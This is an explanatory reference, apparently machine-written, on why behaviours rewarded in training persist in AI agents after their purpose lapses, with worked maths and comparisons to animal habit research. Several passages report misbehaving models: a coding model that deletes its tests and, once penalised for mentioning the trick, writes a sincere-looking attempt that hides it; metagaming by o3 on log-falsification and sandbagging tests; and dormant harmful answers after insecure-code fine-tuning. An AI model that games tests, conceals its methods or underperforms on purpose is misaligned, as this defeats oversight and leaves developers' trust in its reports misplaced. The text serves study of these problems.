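# Vestigial behaviours in trained AI agents: why they outlast their purpose, how to find them and how to remove them

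## What counts as a vestigial behaviour

A vestigial behaviour is one that training once rewarded for a reason that no longer holds, and that still occurs more often than in a comparable model that never received the reward. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that in the spring of 2026 the company's newest chatbot model still tended to use goblin metaphors, a habit left over from a "Nerdy" personality that had already been retired. The definition is this reference's own. The word "vestigial" comes from biology, and most of the AI researchers whose experiments bear on the subject use other terms.

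The lapse is the point at which the reason for a behaviour stops holding. A developer may withdraw the reward, fix a bug that let some trick score well, or retire the feature that the behaviour served. None of these changes alters the model by itself, so whether the behaviour goes away depends on later training.

### How an agent comes by its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, change during training. A model becomes an agent when it is given a goal and some tools, such as a browser, a memory or a computer to operate. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the next action or word. This rule is encoded in the weights and not written down anywhere, so developers learn what it is mainly by watching what the agent does.

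The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with a writing team of over 100 independent experts, describes training as a sequence of stages. In pre-training the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the result is a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular job. Post-training then adapts it. Supervised fine-tuning does this with examples of the wanted output, and according to *Controllable AI* (2026) it mostly draws out and formats abilities that the base model already has. Reinforcement learning does it with reward. ("Fine-tuning" without an adjective covers both.)

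In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from answers the developer supplies. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward, and training changes the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In the notation of *Controllable AI*, training looks for the weights θ that maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over outputs x that the model produces with those weights. A common method is the policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a batch of answers averages 0.4, the update pushes an answer that scored 1 upwards with a strength of 0.6 and an answer that scored 0 downwards with a strength of 0.4. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of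 practical lessons on this kind of training, stresses that it works only on what the model already tries, because an attempt that never occurs receives no reward.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Rewarding the answer also changes the probability of the reasoning that came before it, since both belong to the same attempt. The reward is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes reward hacking as earning a high score on the stand-in while failing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes them. This is ordinary reward hacking while the loophole is open, but any test-rewriting that continues after the developer closes it may be vestigial.

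### The biological comparison

*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) applies the term to a behaviour that natural selection once maintained and that is no longer adaptive, whether or not the animal now performs it less. A well-studied example is the California ground squirrel, which confronts rattlesnakes and throws sand at them. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reports that squirrels near Lake Tahoe, where predatory snakes are absent, still recognise them after an estimated 70,000 years, although they have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom. For *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, Coss and Biardi (1997) showed caged snakes to wild-caught adults from five sites with many snakes and five with few or none,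 and every squirrel treated the snakes as potentially dangerous. The Arctic ground squirrel, however, shows no such recognition after some three million years without snakes. Trained agents differ from animals in how they lose traits. Once selection stops maintaining an animal's trait, mutation alone can erode it over the generations, and a trait that uses energy tends to disappear sooner. A network's weights do not mutate and stay fixed when training stops, and a useless sentence does not reduce the policy's reward unless the reward penalises length. Developers can also train the same model again without the original incentive, which biologists studying wild squirrels cannot do.

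### Measuring what is left

The definition depends on that second model, which serves as the control. To apply the definition, researchers measure how often the behaviour occurs on a fixed set of test prompts in both models at three points: before training first rewarded the behaviour, when that incentive lapsed, and after further training. Ideally, the control starts from the same weights and goes through the same training without the original incentive.

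In an invented example, a shop rewards its customer-service agent for offering a discount code during a promotion. The agent offers codes in 2% of test conversations before the promotion and 40% by the end of it. The shop then drops the reward and continues training the agent on refunds and deliveries, after which the agent offers codes in 25% of test conversations. A control agent that had the same training without the discount reward offers them in 3%.

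| Reading | Agent | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 2% | 2% (same model) | 0 points |
| At the lapse | 40% | 3% | 37 points |
| After further training | 25% | 3% | 22 points |

The promotion is over and 25% is well above 3%, so the behaviour qualifies. The share that persisted is the later difference divided by the earlier one, 22/37, or about 59%. Dividing 25 by 40 gives 62.5%, which is a little too high because it counts offers the agent would have made anyway. The error would be much larger if the refund training alone had taught the control to offer codes in 24% of conversations. The leftover would then be one percentage point, and almost all of the 25% would come from the new training.

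It is important to measure a behaviour before introducing a reward, because the behaviour may already be there. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and many researchers thought reinforcement learning had taught them to do this. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word through the training histories of openly released models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models without the habit, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In OLMo-3, the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a late phase of pre-training whose data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model later raised it from about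 5 to about 12.7. Someone who examined only the final model would attribute the whole habit to the reward, although about two-fifths of it was there before reinforcement learning began.

In the exception among the 18 runs, the base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after reinforcement learning the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model. Reinforcement learning may be able to amplify a word even when the base model almost never uses it.

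What the control has to share with the trained model depends on the explanation one wants to exclude. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned German, switched abruptly to French and later went back to German. They relearned it faster than models that had never met German, among them a group that had begun with English and made the same switch. Without the English group, one could put the advantage down to having changed languages at all. (A trace that speeds up relearning but does not show in the outputs is no vestigial behaviour by the present definition. There has to be something the model does.)

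One trained model and one control are rarely enough, because training involves chance. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. Under the same test prompt, some copies never adopted an unwanted persona and others did so in 90% of answers. The number of test prompts also limits how small a difference the test can detect. The shop's 22-point gap would stand out in a test of 100 conversations per model, but a final rate of 5% against 3% would not, because chance alone easily produces a two-point difference in a sample of that size.

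### Behaviours that look the same from outside

A behaviour may persist because training still rewards it. If the shop also scores its agent by customer ratings, and customers like discount codes, that incentive remains after the promotion ends. Further training will maintain or strengthen the habit, so the remedy is to change the current reward. A developer can check for this by comparing the scores of otherwise similar outputs with and without the behaviour. The check needs care with reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues found that when the scoring rule changed, what their models had learned about exploiting it shifted to whichever gap between the score and the real task still earned reward. An agent that cheats after a patch may therefore have found a new loophole, in which case its cheating is not left over from the old one.

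Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from vestigial behaviour. It occurs when an agent in unfamiliar surroundings remains competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference publication 2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else nothing, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran, quite skilfully, to the end. Their formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting, and that its paths there be more probable if it is optimising some reward than if it is following an arbitrary, unoptimised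 policy.

In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the raw success rate alone would have hidden the failure. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The fix was to change the training levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level.

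Running right was not vestigial in the CoinRun agent, even though training rewarded it because the coin was there and the coin later moved. The agent had the wrong rule while the original reward was still in force, and a test with moved coins would have exposed it before training ended. The discount agent, by contrast, was doing what the shop wanted until the promotion closed. The distinction is a fine one, and a behaviour can become vestigial later. If developers went on training the CoinRun agent with scattered coins and it kept running right more often than a control, the running would count as vestigial from then on. Brown and Young (2026) study a similar case in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, with maze agents whose first goal keeps some of its value after training on a second.

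Some skills remain useful after the task that taught them is gone. An agent that learned to double-check sums for a retired accounting product, and now double-checks delivery charges, will check more often than its control. It has a current reason to check, so the behaviour is not vestigial. Whether a habit still serves a purpose has to be tested, and research on the word "wait" shows one way to test it. Kou and colleagues gave models the opening steps of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar word followed within two sentences. Reinforcement learning on OLMo-3 made the use of these words more sensitive to real errors, but also made them more likely to appear where there was no error. The words are a useful but quite noisy signal, so it would be premature to call them vestigial.

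### Idle, harmful and dormant leftovers

Some vestigial behaviours do almost no harm. If the shop's agent also learned during the promotion to sign off with a cheerful slogan, customers may never notice that the slogan is out of date. Expired discount codes do more harm, because customers will try to use them. The harm also depends on the setting. The same slogan causes problems when the agent's output goes straight into another program that requires a bare number, even if the agent uses the slogan no more often than before.

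A dormant leftover appears only in some contexts, so a test that omits those contexts will miss it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model give harmful or deceitful answers on unrelated subjects too. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the bad answers almost disappeared on ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code, 0.41% of answers were bad, about ten times the rate without that request. The original model's rate was zero. The effect was much larger when the two kinds of data were mixed in a single training set. With 20% insecure code, the rate of bad answers stayed below 0.4% on the ordinary test but reached 22.3% under the coding prompt. These models learned from examples rather than reward, and training on the mixed set never dropped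 the insecure code, so the results are evidence about dormancy in general and only indirectly about vestigial behaviour.

The measured rate of a behaviour is therefore always specific to a set of prompts. A model that matches the control on everyday questions may still show the behaviour more often on prompts that resemble its old training data, and the resemblance may not be obvious from the wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines models whose training prompts openly asked for an unwanted behaviour, a technique meant to stop it from appearing when the request is absent. Some later prompts revived it anyway. The effect was stronger when the model's internal state just before it answered was closer to its state under the training prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

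## Why training leaves useless steps in place

Policy-gradient training makes behaviours more common if they raise the reward and less common if they lower it. A step that does neither stays about as common as it was. A model with one adjustable weight is enough to show why.

Suppose that during the promotion the shop's agent learned to open a page of current offers before replying to a customer. It opens the page with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the weight and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. Let Δ be the average reward when the agent opens the page minus the average reward when it does not. The overall average reward is pΔ plus a constant. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the average reward changes at the rate p(1 − p)Δ. With a learning rate of 1, the policy gradient moves θ by this amount at each update.

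If we treat the updates as continuous time and start from θ = 0, where p is 0.5, then θ after t updates satisfies 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ) = Δt. Twenty updates with Δ = 0.4 make the right-hand side 8, so θ ≈ 1.61 and p ≈ 0.83. When the promotion ends, the page no longer affects the score, so Δ becomes zero and θ stops changing. The agent keeps opening the page 83% of the time however long training continues. If each visit instead lowers the reward by 0.01, θ falls slowly. Returning p to 0.5 takes 800 updates, because 0.01 × 800 = 0.4 × 20.

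| Phase | Δ | Updates | p at start | p at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.4 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Afterwards, if the page costs nothing | 0 | any number | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Afterwards, if the page costs 0.01 | −0.01 | 800 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Lowering p from 0.83 to 0.01 would take about 11,600 updates at the same penalty. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p nears 0 or 1, because training has few chances to compare two choices when the agent nearly always makes the same one. A given penalty therefore moves θ about 14 times more slowly at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.83.

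### Noise, entropy bonuses and normalisation

In real training, p can also shift by accident. A language model's weights each serve many behaviours, so training on something else can change p, as can weight decay, which some developers use to shrink all the weights slightly at every update. The reward signal is also noisy, because each update relies on a limited number of attempts whose scores vary for reasons unrelated to the page. If half of all attempts pass and each update averages over 64 of them, chance alone typically moves θ by about 0.23 over 100 updates, which would leave p at around 0.80 to 0.86. This drift is random in direction, so it makes copies of a model differ without returning them to where they began. It can also hide the effect of a small penalty, since a penalty of 0.01 moves θ by only 0.14 over the same 100 updates.

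An entropy bonus is extra reward for keeping choices varied. In the two-option model, it pulls p towards 0.5 from either side. It would therefore make the agent open the page less often, but it would also make a habit that started at 2% more common. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so an even spread would give each one a tiny probability. The bonus therefore makes any fixed phrase less likely, whether or not the phrase is useful.

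Normalisation can matter much more. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which both of the main experiments below use, scores several attempts at the same prompt, subtracts the group's average and usually divides by its standard deviation. If half the attempts pass, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the 0.01 reduction in reward from the useless step counts as 0.02, and the return to p = 0.5 takes 400 updates. If every attempt passes, that reduction is the only difference left within the group, and the division makes it as large as the difference between passing and failing would normally be. In the idealised model, the return then takes about four updates. Normalisation has no effect on a step that doesn't change the reward, because there is no difference to enlarge.

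### Reasoning text that training no longer needs

Caleb Biddulph's 2025 essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (reinforcement learning) applies a similar argument to chains of thought. Biddulph came to think that much of the text in them was once correlated with high reward but now does nothing, though he had expected training to make every token contribute to the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end has to supervise many tokens. A successful attempt therefore strengthens its idle sentences along with its useful ones. These accidental effects tend to cancel over many attempts, but nothing specifically removes the idle sentences.

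In Biddulph's account, explicit and implicit reasoning compete during training. Early on, writing out the right consideration makes the right answer more likely, so Δ is positive and the model writes it out more often. Meanwhile, the model is learning to get the answer directly from the question, in a single pass through the network. Once it can do that reliably, writing out the consideration earns no extra reward and its frequency stops changing. The written step thus loses its purpose because training has made the model better at the task, even if no developer withdraws anything.

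*Do models say what they learn?* (2025), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, provides some evidence for the first half of this account. They trained a model to approve or reject loan applications under various hidden rules. Before training, they measured whether reasoning that used the relevant attribute, such as income or education, tended to go with correct answers. Training tended to make such reasoning more common if it went with correct answers and less common if it went with wrong ones. These shifts were modest even though the decisions themselves changed almost completely. This is what we would expect if the model soon learned the rule directly and Δ shrank, although the experiment did not track Δ over time.

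Biddulph's clearest candidate for a vestigial behaviour comes from an OpenAI experiment with a coding model that could earn reward by deleting the tests its program was supposed to pass. When OpenAI trained the model on the outcome alone, it wrote a short plan to delete the tests. When OpenAI also penalised any mention of the trick, the model wrote a long, apparently sincere attempt at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph suggests that the attempt is left over from when the model was still trying to solve the problem, though he calls this explanation speculative. The long attempt might also have helped the model avoid the penalty, in which case training was still rewarding it.

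### The loan test

Biddulph predicted that the loan model would make much the same decisions without its reasoning, and Arditi tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned this rule within about 150 updates and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it dismissed the Canadian's $1,090 shortfall but treated the American's as a serious risk.

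Arditi then forced the model to begin its reply with the recommendation. Agreement with the rule fell to 73.6% under the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning, and to 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a decision. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial, since the model could usually do the work without it. He attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format.

The drop is larger than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. Applicants were split evenly between the two nationalities. When forced to answer immediately, the model kept 48% of its advantage over guessing in one version and 63% in the other. The format explains some of the loss, because rewording the instructions recovered 7.7 points with no further training. But the reworded instructions were also new to the model, so the remaining 18.2 points could come from the format, the missing reasoning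 or both. A cleaner test would first have the model practise answering unrelated questions immediately, which could not teach it the nationality rule, and then repeat the loan test.

An earlier experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the reasoning affected the recommendations. They took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality, kept the old reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following the old reasoning rather than the application. When the model could add more reasoning, 75% stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning, only about 37% stayed the same, and the model usually wrote new reasoning that led to the opposite decision.

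One commenter objected that this test is as unnatural as the forced answer, because the reasoning always agreed with the nationality in training and the model had no reason to learn which of the two to rely on. On this view, the model makes its decision at the start, writes a justification and then takes the decision from that text, and longer or more varied training would remove the habit. Arditi accepted that the text is a reliable store for the decision, which means that the model can use its reasoning without strictly needing it. The forced-answer test does not show whether the reward would fall without the reasoning, which is what matters for a policy gradient.

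Another problem with calling the whole reasoning block vestigial is that the block still earned reward. Training gave up to 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to 0.5 for putting the reasoning and the recommendation inside the right tags. Only the block's contents could be vestigial, and the study had no control model trained to decide without them.

### Evidence from other tasks

Such a control exists for a wider set of tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzles and exercises, rewarding them for the final answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each token, forced an answer and compared the probability of the model's original answer at each cut with its probability after the full reasoning. The average difference,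 measured as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, is near zero if the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

In the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, this dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues also trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, the two kinds of training finished about five percentage points apart on average, with direct answering slightly ahead. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason scored 18 points higher. This is better evidence than the loan test because the direct-answer models had practised their format. It shows that the first group of tasks can be done without reasoning, but not that the model that wrote the reasoning could have dropped it.

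The result does not hold for every task. On the hardest level of a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and dependence on the reasoning rose from 0.23 to 0.51. Training seems to reduce this dependence mainly where the model can reach the answer without the reasoning.

Useless text may also never have had a purpose. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined a chess model whose intermediate "thoughts" are internal vectors instead of words. Replacing their content with random noise barely reduced how often the model made legal moves, both before and after reinforcement learning. The content had therefore never mattered, although testing only after reinforcement learning might have suggested that training had made it redundant.

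A similar difficulty arises with easy questions, on which a model may overthink, meaning that it keeps writing after its answer is settled. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested how early two models' final answers could be detected as they reasoned, using probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal activity) and forced early answers. On MMLU, an exam that mainly tests recall, both methods detected the final answer near the start, well before it was evident from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the answer became detectable only gradually. One possible explanation for overthinking follows from the derivation. If long reasoning adds 0.4 to the reward on a fifth of questions and nothing on the rest, a policy that cannot tell them apart still gains 0.08 on average and learns to reason at length on all of them. The habit would then be too general but not vestigial,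 because it would still raise the average reward. Overthinking is vestigial only on questions where the model once needed the reasoning and no longer does. To check for this, researchers would have to test earlier versions of the model on the same questions.

Even useful reasoning can run on too long. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in the models studied, steps beyond a certain point had negligible or negative influence on the answer. On school mathematics problems, that point came at about the fifth step of six.

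Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to judge which steps are useless. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry a model's working state from one computation to the next, whatever they seem to mean in English. The model may therefore need a phrase that looks strange and not need one that looks sensible. Strange text can also have a cause outside the model. After a report of frequent gibberish in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment through a different hosting company. No response scored above 5 for illegibility, and the three that scored 5 were only repetitive or convoluted. The researcher who had reported the gibberish accepted that faulty hosting had probably contaminated the original results.

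### Would a length penalty remove it?

A commenter on Biddulph's essay doubted that useless reasoning would survive if developers penalised length, tested the model on familiar inputs and rewarded only outcomes. The derivation supports the objection. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a useless passage of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.01, as much as opening the shop's page does. The penalty could take hundreds of updates to have much effect, or only a few if GRPO is enlarging small differences in reward on a task the model has mastered. It would also remove any useful passage that raises the reward by less than the penalty for its length.

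Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably work but advised against it because it would encourage the model to pack more reasoning into fewer tokens, perhaps in a form people cannot read. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the discussion cites, worries that a model trained to choose its words carefully might also learn to avoid words that arouse suspicion. Lukas Finnveden has argued the other way, that longer text leaves more room for a hidden message. Biddulph added that leftover reasoning has some value because, like a fossil, it may show how the model used to approach a problem. None of them had experimental results on how much hidden reasoning a length penalty produces.

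Reasoning sometimes disappears without an explicit penalty. Yu and colleagues saw a Llama model stop reasoning almost entirely, an outcome that Biddulph remarked nobody seemed to expect. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, its reasoning shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same collapse in models that read several candidate solutions before answering, and a version trained without any reasoning did only slightly worse. By the derivation, either the text disappeared by chance or it slightly reduced the reward in some hidden way. Longer reasoning may have done so by running out of space, since Yu and colleagues allowed only 1,024 tokens of reasoning and an attempt that never reaches an answer receives no reward. Neither study isolates the cause.

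Developers can also reward a model when its answer depends on its reasoning, rather than when its reasoning is short. When Yu and colleagues added such a reward, answers depended more on the reasoning and accuracy stayed about the same.

### Reasoning about graders who are not there

Some models think about how they are being scored even when the task does not mention scoring. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), found such reasoning in 0.12% of about 300,000 ordinary conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Across groups of tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%. Ordinary users are usually not grading anything, so the reasoning in those conversations could be left over from training, where a grader was always present.

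Reasoning about a grader does sometimes seem to affect the model's decisions. A monitoring model scored its effect on each decision from 0 to 100, and the average over all the conversations was 0.080. If the unaffected conversations scored zero, the affected ones averaged about 67. Some of the affected conversations may also have given the model good reason to think about a grader, for example when a student wanted help with an assignment.

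Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traced metagaming in an earlier model, o3. It increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of capabilities training and release, the rate fell from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task and from 54.9% to 2.7% on a test of falsifying logs, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on a test of deliberate underperformance. The steep fall on the log test is ambiguous, because the model may still have had these thoughts without writing them down.

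Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about the grader is broadly useful for earning reward. If they are right, training on graded tasks still favours it, so it is not vestigial, even though it has no use in most conversations. To show that it is vestigial, OpenAI would need to train a control model on the same tasks, scored so that guesses about the grader earned nothing. It would then continue training the original model under that scoring, check that attempts with and without such reasoning now scored alike, and compare both models on the same ordinary conversations. If the original still reasoned about the grader more often, the excess would be vestigial. If the original did so in 0.12% of conversations and the control in half as many, OpenAI would need about 40,000 conversations per model to detect the difference reliably.

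## Habits: actions that continue after their outcome loses value

Animals also keep doing things that no longer bring them anything they want. Psychologists call an action a habit when it depends on the situation that triggers it and not on the current value of its result. In the standard test, called outcome devaluation, an experimenter trains an animal to act for a reward, makes the reward worthless to the animal, and checks whether it still performs the action.

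Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the other food. (Experimenters usually create such an aversion by making the animal ill with lithium chloride after it eats.) When the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group. This happened whether the two foods had come on separate days or in strict alternation within a session.

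A later test confirmed that both groups had acquired about equally strong aversions, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Withholding the food during the test also matters, because a rat that pressed and then tasted the disgusting pellet could learn from that experience to stop. Without the pellet, a rat will press less than the control group only if it already connects the lever with that particular food and takes account of what the food is now worth.

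This result counted against Edward Thorndike's theory that reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response without the animal learning anything about the reward itself. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) contrasts this theory with Edward Tolman's view that animals learn which action leads to which outcome. Only Tolman's view predicts that a rat will press less as soon as it stops wanting the food.

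*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes Dickinson and colleagues' finding that extensively trained rats kept pressing for devalued food. Many researchers concluded that animals have both goal-directed and habitual control, and that repetition moves an action from the first to the second. Brain studies support this division. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, kept rats' actions sensitive to devaluation. But long training does not always produce a habit. Rats that can choose between two responses during training may remain goal-directed however long it lasts.

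### Attempts to train habits in people

The same change has been hard to produce in people, but Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009. In their study, 31 volunteers pressed keys for two snacks while in a brain scanner, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

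De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by longer training, and failed each time. In two of the experiments, people pressed a pedal to avoid a shock or a loud noise, and the experimenter then visibly disconnected the electrodes or earpiece on one side. In another, people earned coins, some of which later lost their value. The last two followed Tricomi's snack procedure closely, but outside the scanner.

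| Outcome | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

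A Bayes factor of 4 means that the data are four times as probable under the hypothesis that longer training doesn't change the effect of devaluation as under the hypothesis that it does. The noise experiment gives slight evidence that longer training does change the effect, but the pattern isn't the one habit theory predicts, because people given 48 trials differed from those given 4, while people given 96 did not.

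De Wit and colleagues' participants pressed to some extent for devalued snacks, but no more so after longer training. The researchers do not conclude from this that people have no habits. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that an everyday habit takes 66 days to form on average. The instructions also reminded people each day that they could stop pressing. Healthy adults may also form habits but easily override them. The test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, because either could keep someone pressing. This matters for research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, where patients may persist mainly because their goal-directed control is weak.

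Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues later also found no effect of longer training, although Gera's team reintroduced the scanner. In both studies, most participants did not reduce their responses for the devalued outcome even after short training. Both teams proposed that the task creates habits within a day, in which case longer training would have no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Longer training again had no effect among the 107 participants. A statistical grouping put 24 of the 55 people with short training in the less responsive group, but only 12 of the 52 with long training, which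 is the opposite of what the habit theory predicts. People who still rated the devalued outcome as pleasant also changed their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32 in this study and 0.20 and 0.28 in the two earlier studies, which they reanalysed. Some people therefore seem to have kept responding because they still valued the outcome, but this is probably not the whole explanation.

Habits are easier to find when people have little time to think. In experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues review, participants gave the old response when they had to act very fast but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare. A human habit can therefore exist without appearing on an ordinary test, like the dormant leftovers in language models. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that the other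 standard test, in which responding prevents the reward, is no better at revealing habits in people.

### Stored values and planning

The distinction between goal-directed actions and habits resembles one in computer science, between agents that plan and agents that rely on stored values. A planning agent has a model of what each action leads to and uses it to work out the best choice when it needs one. If it knows that the lever produces pellets and that pellets now make it ill, it can stop pressing at once. An agent with stored values keeps a single number for each action, which summarises how much reward the action has brought in the past. Looking up this number is quicker than planning, but the number contains no record of the pellets, so a change in their worth does not affect it.

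In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain both plans and acts on stored values, and that the two methods compete, with the less uncertain one controlling the action. In their account, planning tends to control the action early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. With more experience the stored values become reliable, and the animal can act on them without planning.

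Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the usual rule for learning stored values. For a choice with no later consequences, it reduces to

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

where Q is the stored value, r is the reward just received and η is the learning rate. Suppose that pressing a lever has a value of 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the reward stops. Each unrewarded press then multiplies the value by 0.9. If the best alternative is worth 0.1, an agent that always takes the more valuable action will go on pressing until 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.1. After 21 presses the value is 0.109 and after 22 it is 0.098, so the agent needs 22 presses to change its mind. If each press instead cost 1, six would be enough.

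This rule alone does not explain why longer training makes an action more persistent. If an action's value starts at zero and the agent receives a reward of 1 on each of 10 trials, the value reaches 0.65 and the agent gives up after 18 unrewarded presses. With 50 rewarded trials it gives up after 22 presses, and with 500 it still gives up after 22, because the value cannot rise above 1. Some other factor, such as the competition with planning, must contribute to the effect of overtraining.

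A model whose weights are frozen at release never has those 22 learning trials. It may repeat the action millions of times without reward, but the value stored in its weights stays at 1 because no learning rule is updating it. Unlike a rat, which can eventually learn that the lever has stopped working, the model depends on its developer to train it again.

An agent with frozen weights can still adjust its behaviour in some ways. A language model can respond to new information in its prompt, such as a notice that a promotion has ended. Small networks can respond to recent rewards in a similar way. In one simulation in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), the weights changed only after each block of 100 trials, but the agent's choices within a block took account of recent rewards because its network carried information from one trial to the next.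 Such adjustments last only as long as the information remains available, and the researchers cleared the network's memory after each block.

An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning step by step. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation, which stores how often each situation tends to follow the present one and keeps the rewards separately. Such an agent can respond quickly when a reward loses its value but is slow to adapt when an action starts leading to a different situation. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence that an agent represents outcomes in some form, and weaker evidence that it plans.

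### Habits without values

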